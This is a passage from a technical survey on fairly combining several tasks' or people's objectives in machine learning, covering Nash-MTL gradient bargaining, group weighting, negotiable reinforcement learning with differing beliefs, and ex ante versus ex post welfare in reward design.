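The best direction is v = α₁g₁ + … + α_K g_K, with positive weights that satisfy αᵢ(gᵢ·v) = 1 for every task. With the gradients as the columns of a matrix G, this is GᵀGα = 1/α. A task whose loss would fall only slightly gets a large weight. If a change of units makes a loss 100 times larger, its gradient also becomes 100 times larger, but its weight becomes 100 times smaller, so the step does not change. For two tasks, the rule scales both gradients to the same length and adds them.

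Navon and colleagues call scale invariance the only "non-natural" axiom in this setting but defend it because without it the task with the largest gradient can dominate. Their results on QM9, where a model predicts 11 properties of molecules, support this. Training on the sum of the losses made errors 177.6% higher on average than training a separate model for each property. Nash-MTL reduced this figure to 62.0%. Minimising the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which is also scale invariant but ignores conflicts between gradients, reduced it to 77.8%. Most of the benefit on this dataset therefore came from scale invariance, and bargaining added less.

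On MT10, a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as ten separate models (90%) and far more often than a standard shared model (49%). It took 40.7 seconds per episode of training instead of 7.3. Recomputing the weights only every 100 steps reduced this to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate to 87%.

The bargain applies to each training step, not to the finished model. Navon and colleagues prove that training approaches a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every task, if the tasks' gradients are linearly independent at all points that are not Pareto stationary. Many Pareto stationary points can exist, and the starting parameters influence which one training reaches, so the product does not determine the final trade-off between tasks.

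Later work relaxes the assumption that task gradients are independent, which fails if two tasks are identical. In *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) show that choosing each step by a power mean covers several known methods. The sum corresponds to p = 1, Nash-MTL to p = 0, and MGDA, which helps the task that improves least, to the limit as p goes to minus infinity. Without assuming independent gradients, they prove that a standard measure of distance from Pareto stationarity falls at a rate of 1/√t after t steps.

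Hu and colleagues also found Nash-MTL unstable in practice, because its steps stay the same length even close to a stationary point. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 makes training smoother, but it makes the length of each step depend on the units, although the direction still does not. In a test that traded accuracy against two fairness measures on the Adult income data, the original version was too unstable to include. The rescaled version reached 76.2% accuracy, while the best method reached 79.0% and was fairer on both measures.

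Zhao (2026) shows in *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* that the equation for Nash-MTL's weights has a positive solution exactly when some direction improves every task, and that this solution is unique. Investors use the same equation to make each asset contribute a chosen share of a portfolio's risk, so their algorithms can also compute Nash-MTL's weights. Zhao proves that even approximate weights lower every task's loss if the steps are short enough.

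A designer arbitrarily chooses the form of a loss as well as its unit, and could measure the same kind of error by its absolute value or its fourth power. Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, propose DiBS-MTL, whose simplest version scales each task's gradient to length 1 and adds the results. An increasing transformation of a loss changes the length of its gradient but not its direction, so the step stays the same.

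The method was tested on MT10, with the reward transformed for one task at a time. The table shows the share of all ten tasks completed. FAMO is a method that favours the task improving most slowly.

| Method | Original rewards | Reaching transformed | Window opening transformed | Peg insertion transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| FAMO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
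| Nash-MTL | 0.97 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| DiBS-MTL | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The product itself probably doesn't cause these failures. At any given model, an increasing transformation multiplies a task's gradient by a positive number, which the exact Nash-MTL weights also cancel. With two tasks, Nash-MTL and the simplest DiBS-MTL move in the same direction. The approximate calculation of the weights is a more likely cause. The robot test also goes beyond the invariance result, because transforming a reward is not the same as applying an increasing function to a loss, as Murthy and colleagues acknowledge. DiBS-MTL also lacks a protection that Nash-MTL has, since with three or more tasks the sum of equal-length gradients can make one task worse.

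The evidence on ordinary benchmarks is mixed. On the NYU-v2 dataset of indoor scenes, the best version of DiBS-MTL performed 4.7% better than separate models, and Nash-MTL performed 4.0% better. On QM9, Murthy and colleagues report errors 67.4% higher than those of separate models for DiBS-MTL and 165.1% higher for Nash-MTL. Navon and colleagues reported 62.0% for Nash-MTL, so the difference between the two methods may be due more to the training set-up than to the methods themselves.

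All these methods treat making no change as the fallback. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead computes a fallback from a game in which each task controls its own block of the parameters and adjusts it to lower its own loss. Once the game is close to an equilibrium, where no task can do better by changing only its own block, bargaining starts from the losses reached there. The designer must then choose which task controls which parameters, rather than choosing the fallback directly.

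### What would justify a common scale

A shared unit of measurement does not make utilities comparable. Hospital waiting times can all be measured in days, but a day's delay harms some patients far more than others. Adding up the days is justified only if a day matters equally to every patient, or if the designer first adjusts for how much it matters to each.

Normalising the utilities still involves this judgement. Relative utilitarianism gives each party 0 for its worst option and 1 for its best, then adds the results. If the system must choose one of the three policies in the running example, A scores 1, B about 1.13 and C 1, so B wins. If A becomes unavailable, B and C tie, so the common scale depends on which options are available. It also treats everybody as having the same amount at stake, so a person choosing between two films counts as much as a person choosing between two cancer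 treatments.

Scale invariance discards this information about need as well. Multiplying the second user's utilities by ten can represent either a change of units or a real difference in need, for instance if the system reminds the second user to take medicine and recommends music to the first. In the second case, moving from B to C would lower the first user's utility by 1.5 and raise the second's by 5 on a common scale. The product still selects B, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects the same mixture as before, because neither distinguishes a greater need from a smaller unit.

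Defenders of rules that ignore intensity can argue that this is safer than trusting figures nobody can check, since a rule that responds to scale rewards whoever reports the largest numbers. This argument is most convincing for tasks, which have no needs of their own and whose losses often have arbitrary units. It is less convincing for people when there is good evidence about what is at stake for them.

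Such evidence can be useful without being exact. Sen pointed out that we can conclude without a precise scale that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, and he developed a theory of partial comparability for such cases. Let r be the value of one unit of the second user's utility relative to one unit of the first's. The weighted sum is highest for A if r is below 4/3, for B if r is between 4/3 and 3, and for C if r is above 3. A designer who is confident only that r lies between 1.5 and 2.5 can therefore maximise the sum by choosing B.

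## Whether every party should count equally

Even when utilities share a common scale, a designer has to decide how much weight each party gets. Symmetry requires the parties to count equally, since swapping their names must not change the ranking. But many machine learning papers take groups as the parties, and treating groups symmetrically does not guarantee that the people in them count equally.

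### Groups and individuals

Suppose a system serves 900 people in one group and 100 in another. Two models give the groups these average utilities.

| Model | Group 1 (900 people) | Group 2 (100 people) | Mean of the two groups | Mean of all 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | **0.78** |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.75 | **0.725** | 0.705 |

Weighting people equally selects X, while weighting the groups equally selects Y. Under equal group weights, however, each member of group 2 counts nine times as much as each member of group 1.

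Equal group weights also make the choice depend on where the designer draws the boundaries. If the designer splits group 1 into two age groups of 450 that fare equally well, the mean of the three groups is about 0.733 for X and 0.717 for Y. The choice switches from Y to X, although nobody's utility has changed. The product also switches to X. Maximin selects Y before and after this split, but a split that exposes inequality can change its choice too. If Y gives the older half of group 1 only 0.55 and the younger half 0.85, the lowest group average under Y is 0.55, and maximin selects X.

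Cousins responds with weighted axioms. A group keeps its weight when the groups swap names, and if it splits, its parts' weights add up to its original weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, X scores 0.78 however finely the designer divides group 1. But the axioms do not fix the initial weights. Weights of ½ and ½ also satisfy them, as long as the two halves of group 1 get ¼ each after the split. Weighting groups by size follows only if individuals are the parties that matter, and two states that share a system as equals might reasonably reject that premise.

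### Reasons for unequal weights

Giving someone more weight because of their need can count that need twice, since the objective may already reflect it. If a patient benefits more from an hour of nursing, the patient's utility rises more. If the patient is badly off, the product, leximin and generalised Gini welfare already favour them. A fixed weight also stays in place after the need has been met.

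Contribution matters when, for example, two hospitals pool their data to train a model. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint gains, gives each party the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. *On weighted Shapley values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) studies versions with unequal weights for the parties. If the hospitals produce a benefit of 12 together and nothing alone, the ordinary Shapley value gives each 6, and weights of 2 and 1 give them 8 and 4. The unequal split needs further justification, such as one hospital's larger effort, because neither hospital adds anything without the other. Rewarding contribution also leaves nothing for people who cannot contribute.

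Prior claims can justify unequal shares too. Suppose one university paid for 60% of a computing cluster and another for 40%, and each university's utility (u₁ or u₂) is proportional to its computing time. Maximising the weighted sum 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂ gives the first university the whole cluster. Maximising the weighted product u₁^0.6 × u₂^0.4 gives the universities 60% and 40% of the time.

Expertise is a reason to give more weight to someone's predictions, but not to their welfare. A doctor should have more influence than a patient on the forecast of a drug's effects, but the doctor's health matters no more than the patient's. Deference to experts has limits even for forecasts. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision maker who doubts a whole panel's expertise and picks a safe option against the panel's unanimous preference. The paper treats unanimity as more compelling when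 the experts are knowledgeable or represent diverse opinions.

### Bargaining power and replicated players

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that replicating players under the symmetric Nash product yields exactly the solutions with unequal exponents that Nash's axioms allow when symmetry is dropped. In the running example, policies A, B and C give two users (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5). If the first user stands for three people with identical interests, the product over all four people is u₁³u₂, which equals 1,000 for A, 864 for B and about 410 for C. A system that must pick one policy would then choose A. If the second user stands for three people instead, the products are 10, 384 and about 410, and the system would choose C.

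When the copies are real people, unequal exponents therefore treat individuals equally. Other bargaining rules respond to replication differently. According to *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, replication in Kalai's sense leaves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution unchanged, but the solution can change if the copies can divide a player's utility among themselves as they like. Suppose two people divide the first user's utility freely. Each could get all 10, so the rule gives each of them, and the second user, about 44% of their maximum. The pair gets about 8.7 in total and the second user about 2.0, compared with 7.1 and 3.2 before the split.

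When no extra people exist, the exponents usually stand for bargaining power, and the replication argument does not make them fair. A company may be able to hold out longer than a patients' association because it has more money. Weights that reflect this can help predict the agreement, but they build the company's advantage into the objective. They may also count this advantage twice, because a better outside option already raises the company's fallback.

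There is a practical case for taking power into account. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, warns that states or companies that find a shared AI system unattractive may build competing systems. This is a reason to give every party at least what it would get without the shared system, but not to give the stronger party most of the remaining gains.

Nakada and Nakamura add that bargaining power is often hard to express in a single objective. Some of their solutions use a range of weights and discard an outcome only if another is better under every weighting in the range. In the running example, B has the highest weighted product when the first user's share of the weight is between about 0.29 and 0.73. A designer who is confident only that this share lies between 0.2 and 0.7 would discard A and keep B and C.

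### Parties with different beliefs

Critch's main result concerns parties who disagree about facts. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. The cake will look either red or green to the robot. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, Bob thinks green is 90% likely, and each knows what the other believes.

| Policy | Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs | Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs |
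|---|---|---|
| Always halve the cake | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour, but a robot that gives them constant weights cannot carry it out. It halves the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. With any other constant weights, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

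To see what an efficient robot does instead, let E₁ and P₁ be expectations and probabilities by Alice's beliefs, and E₂ and P₂ the same for Bob. If the robot can randomise between policies, every efficient policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some non-negative weights. When the robot observes o before acting, this total is the sum over all possible observations of

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

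Because the robot can choose a separate action for each observation, after observing o it acts as if Alice's weight were w₁P₁(o) and Bob's were w₂P₂(o). If the weights start equal, a red cake changes their ratio to 9 to 1, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. Three red cakes in a row would make the ratio 729 to 1, if both consider the colours independent. The robot thus gives more weight to the interests of the party who predicts better, as well as to that party's forecasts. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the ratio would never change, and the robot would maximise a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

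Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. The first party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded, while the second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. When moves always succeeded, the agent headed for goal 2 at first, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes. Each success multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight raised it about sixfold. When moves could fail, the first move failed, which the first party had considered impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

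Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each step. The second party stayed optimistic until the agent turned, but the first party lost hope immediately. A party that has lost hope may want to end the cooperation.

Efficiency alone does not make the arrangement fair, since a policy that ignores Bob completely is also efficient. Critch notes that the parties may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. The result also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still sees no reason to change its own. If Bob has information that Alice lacks, she might benefit from trading some of her weight for it.

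### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The cake bet appeals to both parties only because they contradict each other. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement gives an outside observer no reason to act. In his example, a poor country can have a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect it to end a traditional way of life they dislike. The rest value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group must be wrong about its effects.

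Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer can draw only on the inhabitants' reasons, and these conflict. The inhabitants' agreement therefore does not oblige the observer to support the bridge, but it is no reason to oppose the bridge either.

A related theorem concerns parties who disagree about both probabilities and values. If they and a planner all maximise expected utility, each with a single set of probabilities, then under mild conditions a planner who satisfies the weak Pareto principle must adopt one party's probabilities or utilities, and no planner can satisfy the strong principle. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the problem to planners who treat beliefs more flexibly. Roughly, such a planner must ignore someone unless everybody considers the same probability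 distribution most plausible.

Critch's robot avoids the theorem because it has no single probability for red. It uses 90% when calculating Alice's utility and 10% when calculating Bob's. In effect, it assumes that a hidden fact about the world determines whose utility ought to count, and it learns about that fact from the colour of the cake. Critch acknowledges that many people would consider this mixture of facts and values a mistake.

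Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a weaker principle. One option improves on another only if everyone affected prefers it and there is a single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails this test. If Alice and Bob gave red the same probability q, Alice would expect 30q and Bob 30(1 − q). These add up to 30, so they cannot both exceed the 20 that each gets from half the cake.

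The test does allow people with different beliefs to share risk. Suppose an inventor who is 90% sure of success offers an investor half the profits of a start-up, and the investor accepts despite putting the chance at 30%. The deal passes because both would still want it if the investor also put the chance at 90%.

Under this weaker principle, always halving the cake no longer counts as inefficient, so a designer can keep the weights constant. Alice and Bob might reply that they knew they disagreed and chose to bet anyway. Their reply is a good defence of a contract between informed owners, but it hardly justifies a designer arranging bets for users who never agreed to them.

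Later work finds problems with tests of this kind. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that their own test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that people who accept the same range of probabilities can still agree for conflicting reasons, and proposes respecting agreement only when people's tastes are the same.

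Even a shared belief can mislead if people have private information. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both answer "odd". Someone who had drawn a black ball would have answered "even", because the other person probably drew black too, making the total zero. Both must therefore have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), which relies on agreement only where beliefs coincide, acknowledges that private information can undermine its condition too. When the parties may have private information, a designer should find out what they know before acting on their agreement.

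### Whose preferences to learn

Developers also assign weights when they decide whose preferences to spend money on learning. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) studies a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons between answers and uses AI predictions for the rest. Person i's utility Uᵢ is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels meant to represent that person. The developer maximises a weighted power mean of the values Uᵢ + ε, where ε is a positive constant and the mean's parameter, here called ρ, is at most 1. This objective can give someone priority for two separate reasons. Members of a chosen target group get γ times as much weight as everyone else, however accurate their labels are. Lowering ρ favours whoever currently has the least accurate labels, and this priority fades as their labels improve.

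Ding and colleagues prove that equal weights with ρ = 1 can leave a group below a required level of accuracy even when the budget could meet every group's requirement. Some set of group weights always fixes this. But lowering ρ moves the objective towards maximin, and if only one allocation maximises the lowest utility, that allocation is optimal with equal or unequal weights once ρ is low enough.

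The method collects one label at a time, choosing the one with the largest estimated gain in welfare. A small language model predicts every label, and three other models estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be. Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, using synthetic preferences in place of human labels. The method could collect labels for 20% of comparisons, and the target group was a random 10% of the people. The table shows average utility, in per cent, for the simulated people from Africa.

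| Labels | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% human, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20% human, γ = 1 and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% human, γ = 2 and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Giving the target group priority therefore did little harm to everyone else here. But with ρ = 1, doubling the group's weight directed more than a third of the budget to it. Lowering ρ to −5 moved some of those labels back to people whose labels were less accurate.

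Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels from four regions. With γ = 2 and ρ = −5, the method achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought, compared with 50% to 59% for the best rival method. In these tests, the weights, which affect whose mistakes are corrected first, made little difference after training and mattered less than finding the AI's mistakes. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues varied the weights, each measure of utility changed by at most 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points.

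## Whether to balance expected results or actual ones

Even with a common scale and settled weights, a designer must decide whether to balance the parties' expected results or their actual ones, because a policy's results usually depend on chance. A welfare function that ranks outcomes known with certainty does not by itself rank risky policies.

### Two orders of averaging

Let τ be an episode, meaning one run of the system under policy π, and let G(τ) = (G₁(τ), …, Gₙ(τ)) be the parties' returns in it. There are two ways to combine a welfare function W with averaging over episodes:

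- Welfare of expected returns, W(E[G(τ)]), averages each party's return first. Machine learning researchers call it scalarised expected returns.
- Expected welfare, E[W(G(τ))], computes welfare in every episode and then averages. Its technical name is expected scalarised returns.

Economists call balancing expected results the ex ante approach and balancing actual results the ex post approach, because one can consider people's preferences before or after the uncertainty is resolved (Mongin and Pivato, 2018).

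Suppose a system can toss a coin to decide which of two users gets the whole benefit, so the result is (1, 0) or (0, 1). It can instead follow a safe policy that always gives (0.4, 0.4). The generalised Gini weights in the table are 0.7 for the worse-off user and 0.3 for the other.

| Welfare function | Toss, welfare of expected returns | Toss, expected welfare | Safe policy, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
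| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Generalised Gini | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The sum ranks the toss higher in either order, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The other three rank the toss higher under the first order and the safe policy higher under the second. For any concave W, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns.

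Taking the expectation and the minimum in either order has an awkward consequence. Maximising the expected minimum selects the safe policy, which gives both users 0.4, although both expect 0.5 from the coin toss. This violates Pareto efficiency in expected utilities. Maximising the minimum expectation selects the toss, although one user will get 0 however the coin lands, and maximin ranks either actual result below (0.4, 0.4).

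Kim and colleagues recommend expected welfare when a single run matters most, and welfare of expected returns when the system runs many times and rewards accumulate. If the same two users face repeated tosses, their benefits even out. With 16 tosses, the expected minimum of their average benefits is 0.402, and the toss beats the safe policy under both criteria. But if every toss involves two new people, half of the people get nothing, however many tosses there are.

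### Diamond's objection

The dispute goes back to Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's argument for maximising a weighted sum of utilities. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates the objection with one kidney and two people, each of whom gets utility 1 from receiving it and 0 otherwise. Total utility is 1 whether the kidney goes to the first person, goes to the second or is assigned by a coin toss, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss better because it gives both people a chance.

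The independence axiom implies that if the two direct allocations are equally good, a lottery between them is no better than either. The minimum of expectations violates this axiom and ranks the toss higher, as Diamond does, because it is 0.5 for the toss and 0 for each direct allocation. The expected minimum is 0 for all three. Diamond's objection therefore applies to every symmetric welfare function that a planner averages over outcomes, including egalitarian ones.

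Utilitarians can reply, as they can about fair procedures in general, that if people value having had a chance, that value belongs in their utilities, and the toss then has the higher total utility.

Diamond's preference is also hard to carry out. If the coin favours the first person, handing over the kidney gives a minimum expectation of 0, while tossing again gives 0.5, so a planner who reapplies the rule after each toss will keep tossing. To stop, the planner has to commit to the original plan or remember that the second person has already had a chance.

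### Myerson's result on timing

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules make the same choice before and after uncertainty is resolved. Suppose chance will determine whether the parties face the feasible set S, with probability λ, or the set T. They can agree on a plan for both cases now, or wait and choose once they know which set they face. The expected utilities of all possible plans form the set λS + (1 − λ)T. Myerson's linearity condition requires that

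F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T),

where F is the rule that chooses a utility vector. In other words, agreeing early and waiting must give everyone the same expected utility. The sets are convex and comprehensive, meaning that it is always possible to lower someone's utility.

Linearity and Pareto efficiency imply that F maximises a weighted sum. To see why, let F choose x from S and y from T.

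1. By linearity, F chooses λx + (1 − λ)y from the combined set, and by efficiency this point lies on the combined set's frontier.
2. Because the combined set is convex, some non-negative weights make this point's weighted sum the highest in the set.
3. The weighted sum of a plan is λ times its value in S plus (1 − λ) times its value in T. The plan can be best only if x has the highest weighted sum in S and y has the highest in T, under the same weights.

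The same reasoning applies to any number of feasible sets, so one set of weights fits all of F's choices. If F is also symmetric, equal weights fit them.

Rules other than the sum can make the parties disagree about when to decide. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On heads, two users can divide one unit of benefit as they like, and on tails, the first gets 1 and the second 0.2 whatever the system does. If they wait for the toss, maximising the product of their benefits divides the unit equally on heads, so they expect 0.75 and 0.35. If they decide before the toss, maximising the product of their expected benefits gives the first user only 0.1 on heads, and both expect 0.55. The first user will therefore want to wait, and the second will want to decide early. Under the sum, the result on tails only adds a constant, so it cannot affect the choice on heads.

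Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, a weaker condition under which deciding early may raise people's expected utility but must not lower anyone's. Together with Pareto efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives, concavity leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. The product violates concavity in the example, because deciding early lowers the first user's expected utility by 0.2.

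The egalitarian rule passes this test, but it selects the highest point where utilities are equal, so on tails it cuts the first user's utility from 1 to 0.2. Leximin would let the first user keep the extra 0.8, but then deciding early leaves that user 0.2 worse off, as it does under the product.

Prettenthaler, who connects Myerson's linearity condition to Harsanyi's theorem, finds a similar ambiguity in disaster relief. An agency that wants to help the worst-off victims of earthquakes has to allocate money both before and after they happen. The worst-off may be the people at greatest risk before an earthquake, but afterwards they are the people it hurt.

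### Egalitarian replies

According to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014), anyone who wants to be more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose between "irrationality and paternalism". The irrational option is to respect everyone's preferences between lotteries and give up expected utility for the planner, as the minimum of expectations does. The paternalistic option is to keep expected utility and sometimes overrule a preference everyone shares.

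Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends a version of the second option, balancing actual results. Fleurbaey's criterion takes the expected value of each outcome's equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of utility that would be just as good as the outcome if everyone had it. A power mean of people's utilities is an equally distributed equivalent, so maximising its expected value is one way to apply the criterion.

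Under this criterion, the planner overrules the users only when risk creates inequality. In the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the planner knows in advance that one user will have everything and the other nothing. The users agree to the toss only because neither knows who will lose, and the loser would have been better off with 0.4. If the coin instead gave (1, 1) or (0, 0), the expected minimum would be 0.5, and the planner would take the gamble that both users want. The minimum of expectations is 0.5 for both gambles, so it doesn't distinguish the one where users win or lose together from the one where only one user wins.

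Utilitarians can again answer that such a planner is more cautious on people's behalf than they would be for themselves. This answer is strongest when the users had equal chances and agreed to the gamble.

A planner could also combine the two orders. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (2004) shows that several reasonable axioms rule out evaluating policies only before the uncertainty is resolved. For example, averaging the minimum of expectations and the expected minimum gives the safe policy 0.4, the toss 0.25 and a direct allocation 0. This ranking is consistent with Diamond's view that a toss is better than picking a winner directly, and with Fleurbaey's that the safe policy is better still. But averaging has both awkward consequences, since it ranks the safe policy above a toss that both users prefer, and it violates independence.

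### What a reward function can express

Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as a ranking of all policies. They prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking based on several parties' expected returns only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of those returns. Such a reward cannot express maximin unless one party has the lowest expected return under every policy.

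This resembles Harsanyi's theorem, but it allows infinitely many possible episodes and considers only the lotteries that some policy can produce. The result also depends on how a task is defined. If a reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, some Markovian reward would work for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

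They prove a similar limit for risk. No Markovian reward can make an agent maximise the expected value of a nonlinear increasing function of its return, such as the logarithm. Expected welfare therefore faces the same obstacle as the welfare of expected returns, but only expected welfare has a simple remedy. The designer adds each party's running total to the state and pays the agent the change in welfare at every step:

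W(R + r) − W(R),

where R is the vector of totals so far and r the vector of new rewards. Over an undiscounted episode these payments add up to the final welfare minus a constant, so a standard algorithm can maximise expected welfare.

No reward can represent Diamond's preference, even if it depends on the whole history. The expected reward of a coin toss between two policies is always the average of their expected rewards, but the minimum of expectations can rank the toss above both policies. An algorithm that maximises the welfare of expected returns must therefore adjust the parties' weights as their expected returns change. The policy needs no memory, however, because for discounted returns, a policy that randomises based only on the current state can produce every vector of expected returns that a policy with memory can.

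### Learning to maximise expected welfare

Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare in 2022 because they did not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and balanced only on average. They measure welfare by the geometric mean of users' rewards, a form of Nash welfare, and show that an agent can do much better under this objective if it remembers past rewards. In their example, one of n users is chosen at random to receive a reward of 1. The agent then reaches a state that is the same whoever was chosen, and must give 1 to everyone except one user of its choice. An agent that remembers who was chosen can leave that user out, so everyone gets 1 and welfare is 1. An agent that sees only the current state leaves out the right user with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone gets nothing and welfare is 0, so expected welfare is 1/n.

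If the objective is instead the welfare of expected returns, the agent needs no memory here. If it leaves out a user at random, each user's expected return is 1, so the welfare is also 1.

Fan and colleagues also show that expected Nash welfare is hard to maximise even in a deterministic environment. They turn the problem of dividing indivisible goods into a learning problem where each state is a good and each action gives it to one person. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every case. An efficient algorithm does exist for the welfare of expected returns, because the policy can randomise and so divide each good in expectation.

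Their method, Welfare Q-Learning, stores a vector Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates every user's future return. After c steps, the agent picks the action with the highest

W(R + γᶜQ(s, a)),

where R is the vector of discounted rewards so far and γ is the discount factor. It then updates the stored vector using the reward it receives and the future returns of whichever next action has the highest welfare. Fan and colleagues present a proof that the stored values converge, though not necessarily to an optimal policy. The proof assumes that small changes in the stored values cause only small changes in the updates, which is false when two actions are nearly tied. If they promise (4, 1) and (1, 4), a tiny change can switch the update from one vector to the other.

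In two simulated tasks, the method achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum, a rotation among policies that each served one user, and a version of itself that used the same stored values without memory. Rotation came close in the task of running a taxi on several routes but did worse in the task of collecting gold, gems and swords, where it passed up nearby resources. Learning slowed as the number of users grew.

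### Steering a trained policy

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues for the opposite order. The paper holds that averaging a nonlinear welfare function over episodes cannot guarantee fairness, and that a designer should maximise the welfare of expected returns. Its method, QFair, leaves a trained policy π unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of its actions during use:

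π′(a | s, R) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(λQ(s, R, a)).

Here Q is a separate network's estimate of the welfare to be gained after action a, and λ sets how strongly that estimate influences the choice. The network takes the running totals R as an input, as other methods with memory do.

The network learns from the step-by-step changes in welfare described above, which add up to expected welfare, not the welfare of expected returns. The paper treats the two as equivalent, but they can differ when outcomes are uncertain. With Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the coin toss has an expected welfare of 0.3, while the welfare of its expected returns is 0.5. The paper defends the second objective, and its experiments measure the welfare of average returns, so they test whether training on expected welfare also improves the welfare of expected returns.

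The table gives results for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on two tasks: collecting three resources in a maze of four rooms, and harvesting four crops that regrow at different rates. "Lowest" is the smallest return among the objectives.

| Method | Maze, total | Maze, lowest | Crops, total | Crops, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the sum | 290 | 0.03 | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same policy with QFair | 296 | 0.22 | 804 | 0.03 |
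| PPO trained on generalised Gini welfare | 280 | 57.05 | 483 | 52.12 |

QFair reduced relative inequality on both tasks for PPO and for two other algorithms, usually without lowering the total. But the worst-served objective still got almost nothing. One likely reason is that the network learns mostly from the original policy's behaviour, which contains few examples of serving neglected objectives. On a third task, conserving sea otters and abalone, QFair protected the smaller population better than training on Gini welfare did.

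### Parties with different discount rates

The sum avoids the conflict between expected and actual results, but it can still make an agent inconsistent over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. Play has a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play counts half as much as today's, while work has a discount factor of 0.9.

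| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent's best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Under the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate value is a weighted sum of the parties' values, with weights wᵢ. Viewed from today, party i's value one step later has weight wᵢγᵢ, where γᵢ is that party's discount factor. Dynamic consistency requires today's ranking of tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's ranking. If the weights are fixed, this is possible only if all the γᵢ are equal.

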